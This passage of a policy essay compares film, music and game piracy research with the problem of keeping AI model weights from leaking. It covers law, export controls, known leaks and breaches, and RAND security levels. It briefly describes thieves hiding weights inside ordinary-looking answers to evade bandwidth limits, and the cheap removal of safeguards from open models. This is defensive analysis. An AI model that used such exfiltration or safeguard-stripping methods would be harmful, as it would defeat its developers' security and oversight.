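Authorities can also target the supply of pirated files. In January 2012, the American government shut down Megaupload, a major file-storage and sharing site. If the closure mattered, film sales should have risen most in the countries where use of the site had been most common. Danaher and Smith (2014) tested this in *Gone in 60 Seconds* with figures from three film studios. According to World IP Review's *Study reports higher online film sales since Megaupload demise* (2013), they compared 12 countries by the share of internet users who had visited the site in the month before it closed. *Gone in 60 Seconds* estimates that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent.

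Cinemas did not clearly share in the gain from Megaupload's closure. Researchers in Munich and Copenhagen studied 1,344 films in 49 countries. According to Tom's Hardware's *Research: Megaupload Shutdown Impacted Box Office Sales*, they found that the closure lowered box-office revenue overall, though the effect was not always statistically significant, and raised it for films on more than 500 screens. Smaller films may have lost word of mouth when pirates stopped watching and recommending them. That would match Zhang's finding that obscure albums gained most from easier copying.

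Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert tracked individual users' browsing before and after police closed kino.to, Germany's most popular video piracy site, in June 2011. People who had used the site cut their visits to piracy sites by about 30 percent over the next four weeks, but they used lawful film services only about 2.5 percent more. Piracy soon recovered as new sites replaced kino.to. Because several sites now shared the market, closing any one of them would reduce piracy less than closing kino.to had.

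British courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites. In a 2020 paper, Brett Danaher, Jonathan Hersh, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all. When providers blocked a single site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012, its users moved to other piracy sites or to services that disguise their location, and lawful viewing did not increase. But blocking 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014 increased the use of paid streaming services by 7 to 12 percent among the people affected.

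Pirates who lose one site out of twenty can click on another, but if most of the sites are blocked at once, they have to search for one that works or pay for a service that bypasses the block, and Netflix may then be less trouble. All the films on the 53 blocked sites remained available. To the extent that the blocks worked, it was because they made piracy inconvenient enough that people who did not care very much gave it up.

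### Protecting a game for its first twelve weeks

Games earn much of their money soon after release, so copy protection that eventually fails may still be worth buying. In a 2024 paper, William Volckmann studied 86 games sold on Steam with Denuvo, a widely used copy protection system that hackers usually need some time to break. Games lost about 20 percent of their total revenue on average when hackers broke the protection in the first week, but close to nothing when it held for at least twelve weeks.

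For a game that would otherwise earn $50 million, twelve weeks of protection are therefore worth about $10 million. After that, the publisher could remove the protection, and spare its customers the nuisance, at almost no cost. Volckmann did not have the publishers' sales figures and had to estimate the pattern of sales from user reviews and player numbers. Hackers also choose which games to attack first, and those games may differ from the rest in ways that affect sales. Even so, the result fits the view that control delays copying, and in this case, unusually, the owner knows how long the delay needs to last.

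### Have too many subscriptions revived piracy?

Netflix once offered a wide range of films and series for one price, but studios then withdrew their own titles to start rival services. Many people blame this for a return to piracy, which would fit Newell's argument. Someone who wants one series from each of five services at $12 a month has to pay $60 a month, or subscribe to one service at a time and wait to watch the rest.

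The NBC study supports part of the claim by showing that withdrawing titles from a popular shop increases their piracy. But NBC's viewers had nowhere else to buy digital copies of most of those episodes. A film that moves from Netflix to a rival remains on sale, though getting it takes extra money and effort.

Recent figures for visits to piracy sites do not clearly show a revival. The European Union's intellectual property office, EUIPO, estimated that the average internet user in the EU visited such sites about ten times a month in 2023, about the same as in 2022. MUSO, a London company that measures piracy traffic, counted 215 billion visits worldwide in 2022, 229 billion in 2023 and 216 billion in 2024.

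| Type of content | Visits in 2024, by MUSO's count |
|---|---|
| Television | 97 billion |
| Publishing, largely Japanese comics | 66 billion |
| Film | 24 billion |
| Software | 15 billion |
| Music | 14 billion |

Publishing was the only one of the five categories in which piracy visits grew, by about 4 percent, and competing film subscriptions cannot explain that growth. Visits for films fell by 18 percent, even though film catalogues were still split among services. This fall doesn't refute the claim that split catalogues increase piracy, because Hollywood's 2023 strikes had left fewer new films to pirate. The claim is most plausible for television, which accounted for nearly half the visits.

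Visits are also a crude measure, since one person may visit five sites to find one film. A better test would follow particular titles as they move from one service to another and compare them with titles that stay put, as Danaher and colleagues did with NBC. Splitting catalogues has probably increased piracy of some programmes, but the published totals don't show by how much.

### Which approach worked, and for how long

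| What changed | Compared with | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC left iTunes | Other American networks | Piracy up 11.4% over two weeks | One index of pirated files |
| Free channels for pirates | Random households without the gift | No change in the chance of using BitTorrent over 45 days | Few of the films they wanted |
| Spotify grew | Countries where it grew less | Less piracy, revenue unchanged | Its growth was not random |
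| Record companies dropped copy protection | Albums still protected | Digital sales up 10% | Measures sales, not piracy |
| France's warning law | Five European countries | iTunes sales up 22 to 25% for two years | One country |
| Sweden's identification law | Norway and Finland | Traffic down 16% and music sales up 36% for six months | Traffic stands in for piracy |
| Megaupload closed | Countries where fewer people used it | Studios' digital revenue up 6.5 to 8.5% | Leaves out cinemas |
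| Kino.to closed | Other German internet users | Piracy down about 30% for four weeks | Covers one site's users |
| Britain blocked one site | People who used it less | No increase in lawful viewing | Users chose their own sites |
| Britain blocked 19, then 53 sites | People who used them less | Paid streaming up 7 to 12% | Users chose their own sites |
| Hackers broke a game's protection in week one | Games protected for longer | Revenue down about 20% | Sales estimated from reviews |

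The 11 percent rise in downloads and the 25 percent rise in iTunes sales are changes in different quantities, so comparing them cannot show which approach does more. France's increase also came from a small base, since only about a fifth of French music sales were digital.

The two approaches work on different people. Lawful access seems best at keeping customers who have not yet learned to pirate. It does much less to bring back those who have, unless it offers nearly everything they want. Enforcement has produced larger measured rises in sales, but mostly where people expected it to be serious or where it targeted many sites at once. In Sweden, the effect faded when nobody was punished.

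There is some evidence that enforcement and legal access reinforce each other. Swedes who were scared off piracy in April 2009 could turn to Spotify, and digital sales held up after the fear faded. British site blocks moved people to Netflix only because Netflix was available. In the trial, free channels changed little while piracy remained as easy as before, and Godinho de Matos and colleagues concluded that sellers must first make piracy more difficult. I expect a short, frightening burst of enforcement to help most just after a decent legal service opens. But none of these studies varied enforcement and legal access at the same time, so the size of any combined effect is unknown.

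Five of the studies in the table share authors at or close to Carnegie Mellon University, whose piracy research has received data and money from the entertainment industry. The evidence is therefore less independent than the number of papers suggests. These ties don't make the studies wrong, and the same group reported that blocking The Pirate Bay did not increase lawful viewing, a result unwelcome to the industry.

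### Protecting revenue and denying possession

If the weights of a leading hosted model leaked, most of its customers would have little reason to look for the file because, unlike a pirated film, it would be expensive to use. On the earlier assumptions about rent and speed, one person running a model the size of Kimi K3 on sixteen rented processors, with no one to share them, would pay about $405 per million output tokens, 27 times the $15 Moonshot charges. Small models are different, since they run on a computer the user already owns.

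Cheap hosted access should therefore reduce casual copying of large models even more than it has reduced casual copying of films. An owner worried about revenue can offer that access without doing more to prevent copying, and treat the remaining pirates as Valve treats people who pirate its games.

People the owner refuses to serve cannot buy lawful access, so its price and convenience do not affect whether they copy. They will copy whenever the copy is worth more to them than the trouble and the expected penalty. A foreign intelligence service has no penalty to fear, so it weighs the value of the copy only against the trouble of getting the file and running it.

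Enforcement also has to be far more effective to deny access than to protect revenue. The Megaupload closure was a success for the studios because their revenue rose by several percent, although anyone who still wanted a pirated film could find it elsewhere. Suppose a developer wants to keep a leaked model from 20 groups, each with an even chance of getting it. Enforcement as effective as the closure of kino.to might cut each group's chance by 30 percent, from 50 to 35 percent. If the groups act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 99.98 percent. To bring that below 10 percent, the developer would have to cut each group's chance to about half a percent.

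Another problem with the averages in the table is that, modest as they are, they probably overstate how well such measures would keep weights from determined groups. In the trial of free channels, households that used BitTorrent moderately responded most, and the heaviest users changed less. The British blocks worked on people who gave up when piracy became tiresome. Someone willing to steal a model to build a weapon is unlikely to give up for that reason.

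The length of protection needed also differs. Twelve weeks of protection saved nearly all of a game's revenue because most people who would pay full price had bought it by then. A model has no similar point after which it no longer needs protection, because it can stay dangerous long after it has stopped earning much.

Serving ordinary users well could still help a little with denial, though indirectly. BitTorrent gets faster and more reliable as more people share a file, and the old seasons of *Xena* turned up on Mininova only after thousands of iTunes customers had lost their legal source. If few people want a leaked model, fewer will store it, repair it, shrink it to fit cheaper machines or explain how to run it. A small group without much expertise might then fail to get it working, though a capable group needs only one good copy and can do the rest itself.

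The NBC episode also suggests a risk in withdrawing a model that people rely on, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Customers never had the model files, so they could not upload copies. But they could move to an open-weight model, which no developer can switch off. Setting one up takes effort only once, much like learning to use BitTorrent, so some customers who did it may not have come back.

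## Can the law reach model weights?

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an order from the US Commerce Department, but governments rarely intervene so directly. Most of the law that applies to model weights only gives the owner a right to sue. The owner then has to find a defendant and persuade a court that the right exists, which is in doubt for copyright.

### Who is the author of a trillion numbers?

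American copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was an AI system. Engineers write a model's training code and choose its data and size, but nobody picks the trillion numbers in the finished file. An algorithm sets them by adjusting each one to reduce the model's errors.

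A photograph can be copyrighted even though a camera does the recording. In 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, the costume and the light. A developer could make the same argument for model weights, but the comparison seems weak because the photographer wanted a particular image, whereas engineers would accept any set of numbers that performed equally well. Numbers chosen purely for performance also look like a method or a system, which copyright does not protect. The cost of a training run does not help the developer either, because *Feist* held that labour alone does not earn copyright.

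Whether the law can reach model weights is unsettled, and the question matters most after the weights leak. A copyright owner can send a notice to a site such as Hugging Face, which has to remove the file or risk liability. Meta sent such notices after its first Llama model leaked in 2023, but no court ruled on whether the company owned a copyright in the weights.

People whose work went into the training data may have a claim too. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier, London's High Court had held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training photographs, because it did not store them. Both rulings were open to appeal. If the Munich view prevails, a music publisher could make a German host take down a model even if its developer wants it to be freely available.

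### Trade secrecy ends with the secret

Trade secret law fits hosted weights much better than copyright does, because it doesn't require an author. It works against insiders whom a court can reach. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

Like any trade secret, model weights lose their protection once a thief has posted them and enough people have downloaded them. The developer then probably has no claim against someone who finds the file on a public site, and it never had one against a competitor who independently trains an equally good model.

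Distillation is harder to classify. A customer who buys answers has not obviously taken a secret, since the developer sends answers to anyone who pays. But developers could cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Compulife's website gave free insurance quotes one at a time, and a competitor used a program to collect millions of them. A federal appeals court in Atlanta held that taking so many could amount to stealing the underlying database, even though anybody could look up a single quote. Anthropic could make the same argument about 16 million exchanges with Claude. The analogy is imperfect because the quotes were part of Compulife's database, while a model's answers are not part of its weights.

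Even a strong legal claim is of little use against a company that can ignore American courts. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill*, the Center for Data Innovation (2026) judges that trade-secret law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, are probably too weak to stop industrial-scale extraction by state-affiliated actors.

### What a licence can ask of people who download

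Licences for open-weight models vary widely. Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the file as long as they include a short licence notice when they share it. Kimi K3's licence sets much stricter terms for large hosts.

If weights are copyrightable, such terms can matter even to people who never agreed to them. Robert Jacobsen, who gave away software for controlling model railways, sued a company for using his files without crediting their authors, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that breaking the conditions of a free licence can be copyright infringement. If weights are not copyrightable, Moonshot has only a contract, and like ProCD's, it does not bind a stranger who gets the file from somebody else. How much of an open-weight licence is enforceable therefore depends largely on the unsettled question of authorship.

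Enforcement is difficult in any case. Meta's licence for Llama forbade military use, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said this use was unauthorised but could do little else.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, warns that Chinese developers are tightening their licence terms as American companies come to depend on their models. It adds that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Either change could make the next version expensive or unavailable. Governments worry that released copies are permanent, but this also protects customers, because a company that already holds GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence can generally keep using it.

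### Export controls and published files

Governments, unlike owners, can impose export controls, which restrict what may cross a border. These controls cover technology and information as well as goods (Cremean, 2026). Violating them can lead to heavy fines or prison, whether or not anyone owns a copyright.

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that applied export controls to model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the policy, says the rule created a new category for certain closed models. The category began at 10^26 training operations (individual additions and multiplications). Running 20,000 processors, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 145 days to reach that threshold. Developers would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries.

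The rule exempted every model whose weights were public. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, because there is little point in guarding a file when anyone can download a better one. Each strong open release would therefore have left fewer models under control.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the exemption left most open development outside the controls. But the exemption follows from a general principle of American export law. Information that anyone can get and pass on without restriction mostly falls outside the regulations, which is why a physicist can publish a paper without checking who will read it abroad.

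Export controls generally exempt published information, but there are exceptions. In 2013 the State Department ordered a Texas group, Defense Distributed, to take down its plans for a 3D-printed pistol. People had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed online. In 2020 the Commerce Department nevertheless wrote rules that keep certain printable gun files under export control even after somebody has posted them. It could write a similar exception for dangerous weights. The threat of prosecution might well stop an American laboratory from publishing a model, but it would not remove the copies of a model already released.

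On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the Biden rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In the meantime, the administration adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

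### The letter of 12 June 2026

Thirteen months later, the same administration went further than the Biden rule it had dropped, which concerned sending weights abroad. The letter that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 concerned letting foreigners use a model whose weights stayed where they were.

The Commerce Department sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department regularly sends such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers. This one covered every foreign person, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

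Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown trace the order to another American company, which had told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic answered that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day because it could not tell which customers were foreign.

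On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but it did not address Fable 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the Commerce Department withdrew the order.

Its legal basis was doubtful. The department had written in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on somebody else's servers is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access and would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. One of the letter's two grounds was the risk of helping military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That risk is plausible for a hacking tool, but it doesn't easily explain cutting off Canadians. Legion LegalTech, an American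 customer with employees in Canada, sued. The withdrawal resolved its immediate complaint, so the courts may never decide whether answering a foreigner's question is an export.

### Why the order would have failed against a downloaded model

The order, delivered in a single letter, nevertheless worked within hours. Every question to Fable 5 passed through servers that Anthropic controlled, and Anthropic is an American company with a great deal to lose by defying its government.

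If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights in May and received the same letter in June, it could have closed its own service and deleted the download page. But a bank in Singapore with a copy could have kept running the model. The Commerce Department would have had to write to every American host separately and would have had no practical way to make most foreign holders stop.

The reported weakness would also have been permanent, because Anthropic could not have strengthened the safeguards in other people's copies. Anyone with a copy could have removed the safeguards entirely. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing them from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

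Customers who lost access to Claude soon had alternatives. On 13 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases responses to the American order. The advertising may have been, but a leading model takes too long to train for the order to have changed much more than the release date and the marketing. The releases are better evidence that substitutes already existed than that the order created them.

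### Restricting Chinese open-weight models

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, officials in Washington turned their attention from American hosted models to Chinese open ones. They looked for ways to discourage American companies from using the Chinese models without banning them outright, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reported.

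| Measure | Whom it would bind | Who could ignore it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List | Exporters that supply them | People who already have the weights | Zhipu is on the list, but no additions over distillation had followed by mid-October |
| Financial sanctions | Americans and banks that deal with the developer | Foreign users and hosts | Threatened, not imposed |
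| Procurement rules | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Everyone else | Partly in use |
| Liability for hosts | American companies that run the models for others | Foreign hosts and people with their own machines | Discussed, not enacted |
| Compulsory disclosure | American companies that use the models | Individuals and foreign companies | Under discussion |

The Entity List mainly restricts what people may send to a listed company. ChinaTechNews describes a listing as a way to block American access to the company's technology, but Zhipu's listing did not stop Americans from downloading GLM-5.2. A listing can make chips and other American supplies harder for a developer to get, which affects its future models more than those it has already released.

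In the industry letter of 24 July, Nvidia and other signatories ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power. OpenAI and Google signed it, although both sell hosted models. So did DoorDash, one of three companies whose use of Chinese models the House committees were investigating. The signatories concede that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need access to models as capable as the attackers'.

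Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and said that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. For an open-weight model, the test has to come before release, since a regulator that finds a problem afterwards can only warn people. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. His greatest worry is an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI. That has little to do with published weights, because such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army.

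Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also rejects bans, but argues that the industry campaign went too far if it meant to exempt open models from duties to reduce foreseeable risks. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban on Chinese models to the steep American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices.

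By autumn the proposals had become milder. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. In November officials were discussing a rule that would require companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service runs on Qwen, to disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support, according to its story on ChinaTechNews, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The chairmen of the two House committees asked President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computers and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

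### The bill and the memorandum on distillation

Distillation is a different target for the law because it involves identifiable companies breaking an American developer's terms. In April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, issued a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4. A memorandum can direct federal agencies, but it cannot create a crime or fine a foreign company. In July, as Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, the White House made the accusation about Kimi K3 that the three agencies repeated in September, but this did not remove the model from anyone's computer.

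Penalties would need legislation. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on 15 April. The bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week after its introduction. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* that carrying it out would cost $35 million up to 2031.

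Sanctions deter a company only if it expects to lose more from them than it gains from the conduct they punish. Suppose distillation saves a developer $200 million and sanctions would cost it $500 million in foreign sales. The developer has reason to stop if it thinks the chance of sanctions is above 40 percent. If it sells almost entirely in China and sanctions would cost it only $100 million, it still gains from distillation even if sanctions are certain.

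The bill has stalled. The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, lists no vote in the full House, and Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November. It will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Center for Data Innovation shares the bill's aim but wants changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

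A separate, more modest bill from October would produce federal guidance on distillation attacks, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Developers have already taken measures of their own. In October, Anthropic restricted customers' ability to edit a conversation's history, one of the methods it says distillers use to extract a model's reasoning.

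### Are weights a form of speech?

Any American law against publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The closest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley doctoral student who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. Export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that his source code was protected speech, because programmers use code to explain ideas to one another. The court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and no final ruling followed.

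An article in Lawfare argues that this reasoning does not extend to weights, which only instruct a machine. People don't read weights to learn what their author thinks. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a rule on transmitting weights would regulate what they do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such rules even for source code. Another Lawfare article argues the opposite, that a language model is a model of human expression and so has a claim to the strongest protection. Under that protection, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling purpose and went no further than necessary.

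The case for regulation is stronger when a law targets a measured ability, such as writing working exploits, than when officials object to what a model says about Taiwan. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Model weights differ from printed propaganda, but a ban on Chinese models for their political slant would invite comparison with that law.

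In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question open but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Courts have required such protections of film censors, who must decide quickly, justify any refusal and allow prompt review by a judge. The private letter to Anthropic came without published criteria.

Since 1988 the main American sanctions law has exempted "informational materials" such as books, films and recordings. In 2020 a federal judge relied on this exemption to block part of the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok. It is an open question whether the exemption covers a file of model weights.

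### Who would obey, and who would not

A ban would work on a large company like Airbnb, which has lawyers, auditors and assets that a court can seize, and which can switch to another model. If the goal is to keep American banks and power companies from depending on Chinese software, or to deprive Chinese developers of American revenue, binding such companies may be enough, however many copies remain in circulation. But as Amodei pointed out, a ban would do nothing to stop hackers from getting a model they can use for hacking.

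Rules for hosts would affect more people. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on models, argues that companies providing access are often in the best position to act. If American hosts dropped Kimi K3, a small company that wanted to keep using it could rent sixteen processors for $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. That would buy 2.3 billion output tokens at Moonshot's price of $15 per million, far more than most small companies need, so most would switch to another model. Anyone less concerned about the law could buy access from a host abroad. Rules for hosts also wouldn't affect models that run on a home computer, since those don't need a host.

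Even willing companies may not know what they are using. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American telephone networks. Inspectors could find a radio on a tower, but people can rename and modify a model and build it into another product. A hotel that buys a booking assistant may not know that it runs on Qwen. A disclosure rule would reveal this only if every supplier in the chain kept honest records.

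Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if they apply at the right chokepoints. The Commerce Department's latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, applies to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence when data centres use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Because the rule covers chips, the department does not have to argue, as it did in June, that access to a model is an export. The rule could slow the training of the next Chinese model. It is much less likely to stop a criminal group from renting sixteen chips to run Kimi K3, because the amount is small and the group is unlikely to say it is headquartered in China.

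## How long does one holder keep a model to itself?

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It has never published the model's weights, and no theft of them has come to light. But within two years Meta had trained OPT-175B, a model of the same size that it described as comparable to GPT-3, and was giving the weights to researchers who applied for them. People outside OpenAI then had a model that could do much the same things, even though OpenAI had kept GPT-3's weights to itself.

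A holder can therefore lose its exclusive position in two ways. The file can get out, because the holder publishes it, someone with a legitimate copy leaks it, or a thief takes it. Or other people can build a model with the same abilities without seeing the file.

### Two leaks by people who were allowed to have the file

Meta announced its first LLaMA models, in four sizes, on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link to all four models on the message board 4chan. Together the models had about 117 billion parameters, or 235 gigabytes at two bytes each. Downloading that much takes a little over five hours on a 100-megabit home connection. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest model on a MacBook. Within days hobbyists had it running, very slowly, on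 a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and that it stood by its release strategy. It did not say how many people it had approved by 3 March, so nobody can estimate how likely each one was to leak the model. It had probably approved many, since it had counted more than 100,000 requests by July, when it released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download.

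The French company Mistral shared a model with far fewer holders, and it still leaked. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded the 70-billion-parameter model, called Miqu, to Hugging Face. Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. He described it as an old model, built on Llama 2, that Mistral had given to a few selected customers so they could start work quickly.

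The leaked copy carried a watermark, which could help trace it but not prevent its use. Its numbers had been rounded to save space. Within days people had converted it back to a format suitable for further training, although the precision lost in rounding could not be recovered. Mensch did not demand its removal, and joked on its Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider attribution. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it launched a better model, Mistral Large, on 26 February.

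### What intruders reached at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that an intruder was using its internal credentials. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, compares the company's two bulletins. In the first, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, 34 days after the discovery, it said the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

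An incomplete set of weights does not normally run, because each layer works on the previous layer's output. Fireworks has not said whose models they were or how much was missing. If a customer had adapted a public model, a thief might be able to fill the gaps with the matching parts of the original. Fireworks mostly serves open-weight models, and nothing it has disclosed suggests that the intruder reached the weights of a leading closed one.

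On 24 October, a second intrusion exposed more customer data. It came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Customers who gave Fireworks their files were also relying on this provider, which they may never have heard of. An owner counting the holders of a file should include each holder's suppliers.

Fireworks linked the attack to criminals who sell stolen access to language models. Google's investigators have seen such thieves run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). At Claude Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, $100,000 buys two billion output tokens. These criminals have little reason to want the weights, because a stolen password lets them use both the model and the processors that run it at the victim's expense.

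### Has anyone stolen a leading closed model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. No confirmed theft of a leading closed model's full weights seems to have become public since. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks do not count as thefts here, because the people who leaked them probably had legitimate copies.

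The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Let *p* be the chance, before looking at the news, that somebody has stolen such a model, and *d* the chance that a theft would have become public. If no theft has become public, the chance that one happened is:

*p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*)

Suppose the chance *p* that a model has been stolen is 30 percent before accounting for the lack of public reports. Having no reports lowers that chance to 4 percent if nine thefts in ten would become public, but only to 26 percent if one in five would.

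For a theft by a government, *d* is probably low, because the thief would keep quiet and the developer would still have its file. Even professional defenders can be slow to notice an intruder. Hackers working for Russian intelligence got into Microsoft's systems in late November 2023 and went on to read senior executives' email, but Microsoft didn't detect them until January.

A developer that notices a break-in may also keep it from the public. Early in 2023, someone got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff in April, but the public learned of it from the *New York Times* in July 2024. The intruder reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

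The lack of reports is much better evidence that nobody has published the weights of a leading closed model. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks were news within days because the leakers wanted others to use the models. If Claude Fable 5.2 were on a file-sharing site, thousands of people would be running it or trying to.

### Five levels of security for weights

In 2024 RAND published a study of what it would take to protect model weights from different kinds of thief. The study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which attackers could manage each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study also defines five security levels. The table paraphrases their definitions as given in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

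| Level | Whom it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or pick targets at random |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable institutions, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

Much of RAND's advice is about reducing the number of places from which the file can leak. RAND recommends that developers keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, prepare for disloyal employees and hire outsiders to attempt a theft.

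Anthropic's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), aims to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. This standard, roughly SL3, covers criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes that do not single out their target. Anthropic expects to need a higher standard that would stop theft by states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment on security at all. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still described protection against the strongest attackers as one of the hardest problems in the field in July 2026.

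Because answers are so much smaller than weights, a developer can also limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights and still serve its customers. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to do this. A limit of one megabit a second would allow about 31 fairly long answers a second, or 2.7 million a day. At that rate, copying a file the size of Kimi K3 would take 144 days if the thief used the whole connection, and almost 40 years if the thief could use only 1 percent of it without being noticed.

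A thief might try to hide pieces of the weights inside answers that look ordinary. *Verifying LLM Inference* proposes checking that the model would really have produced the outgoing answers. The aim is to make secret copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes a stricter version. Weights would stay in enclaves, each inside a single facility, with no direct network link to any other enclave. Any transfer above the limit would have to go on encrypted disks. This would complicate training one model across several sites, a problem the standard lists as a key open question.

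### How long the public lead lasts

Even if a developer guards its model file well, others may publish an equally good model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long this takes. For each major open-weight release, he calculates the time between the day a closed model scoring at least as high first became publicly available and the day the open weights were published. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that rates old and new models on the same scale.

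| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
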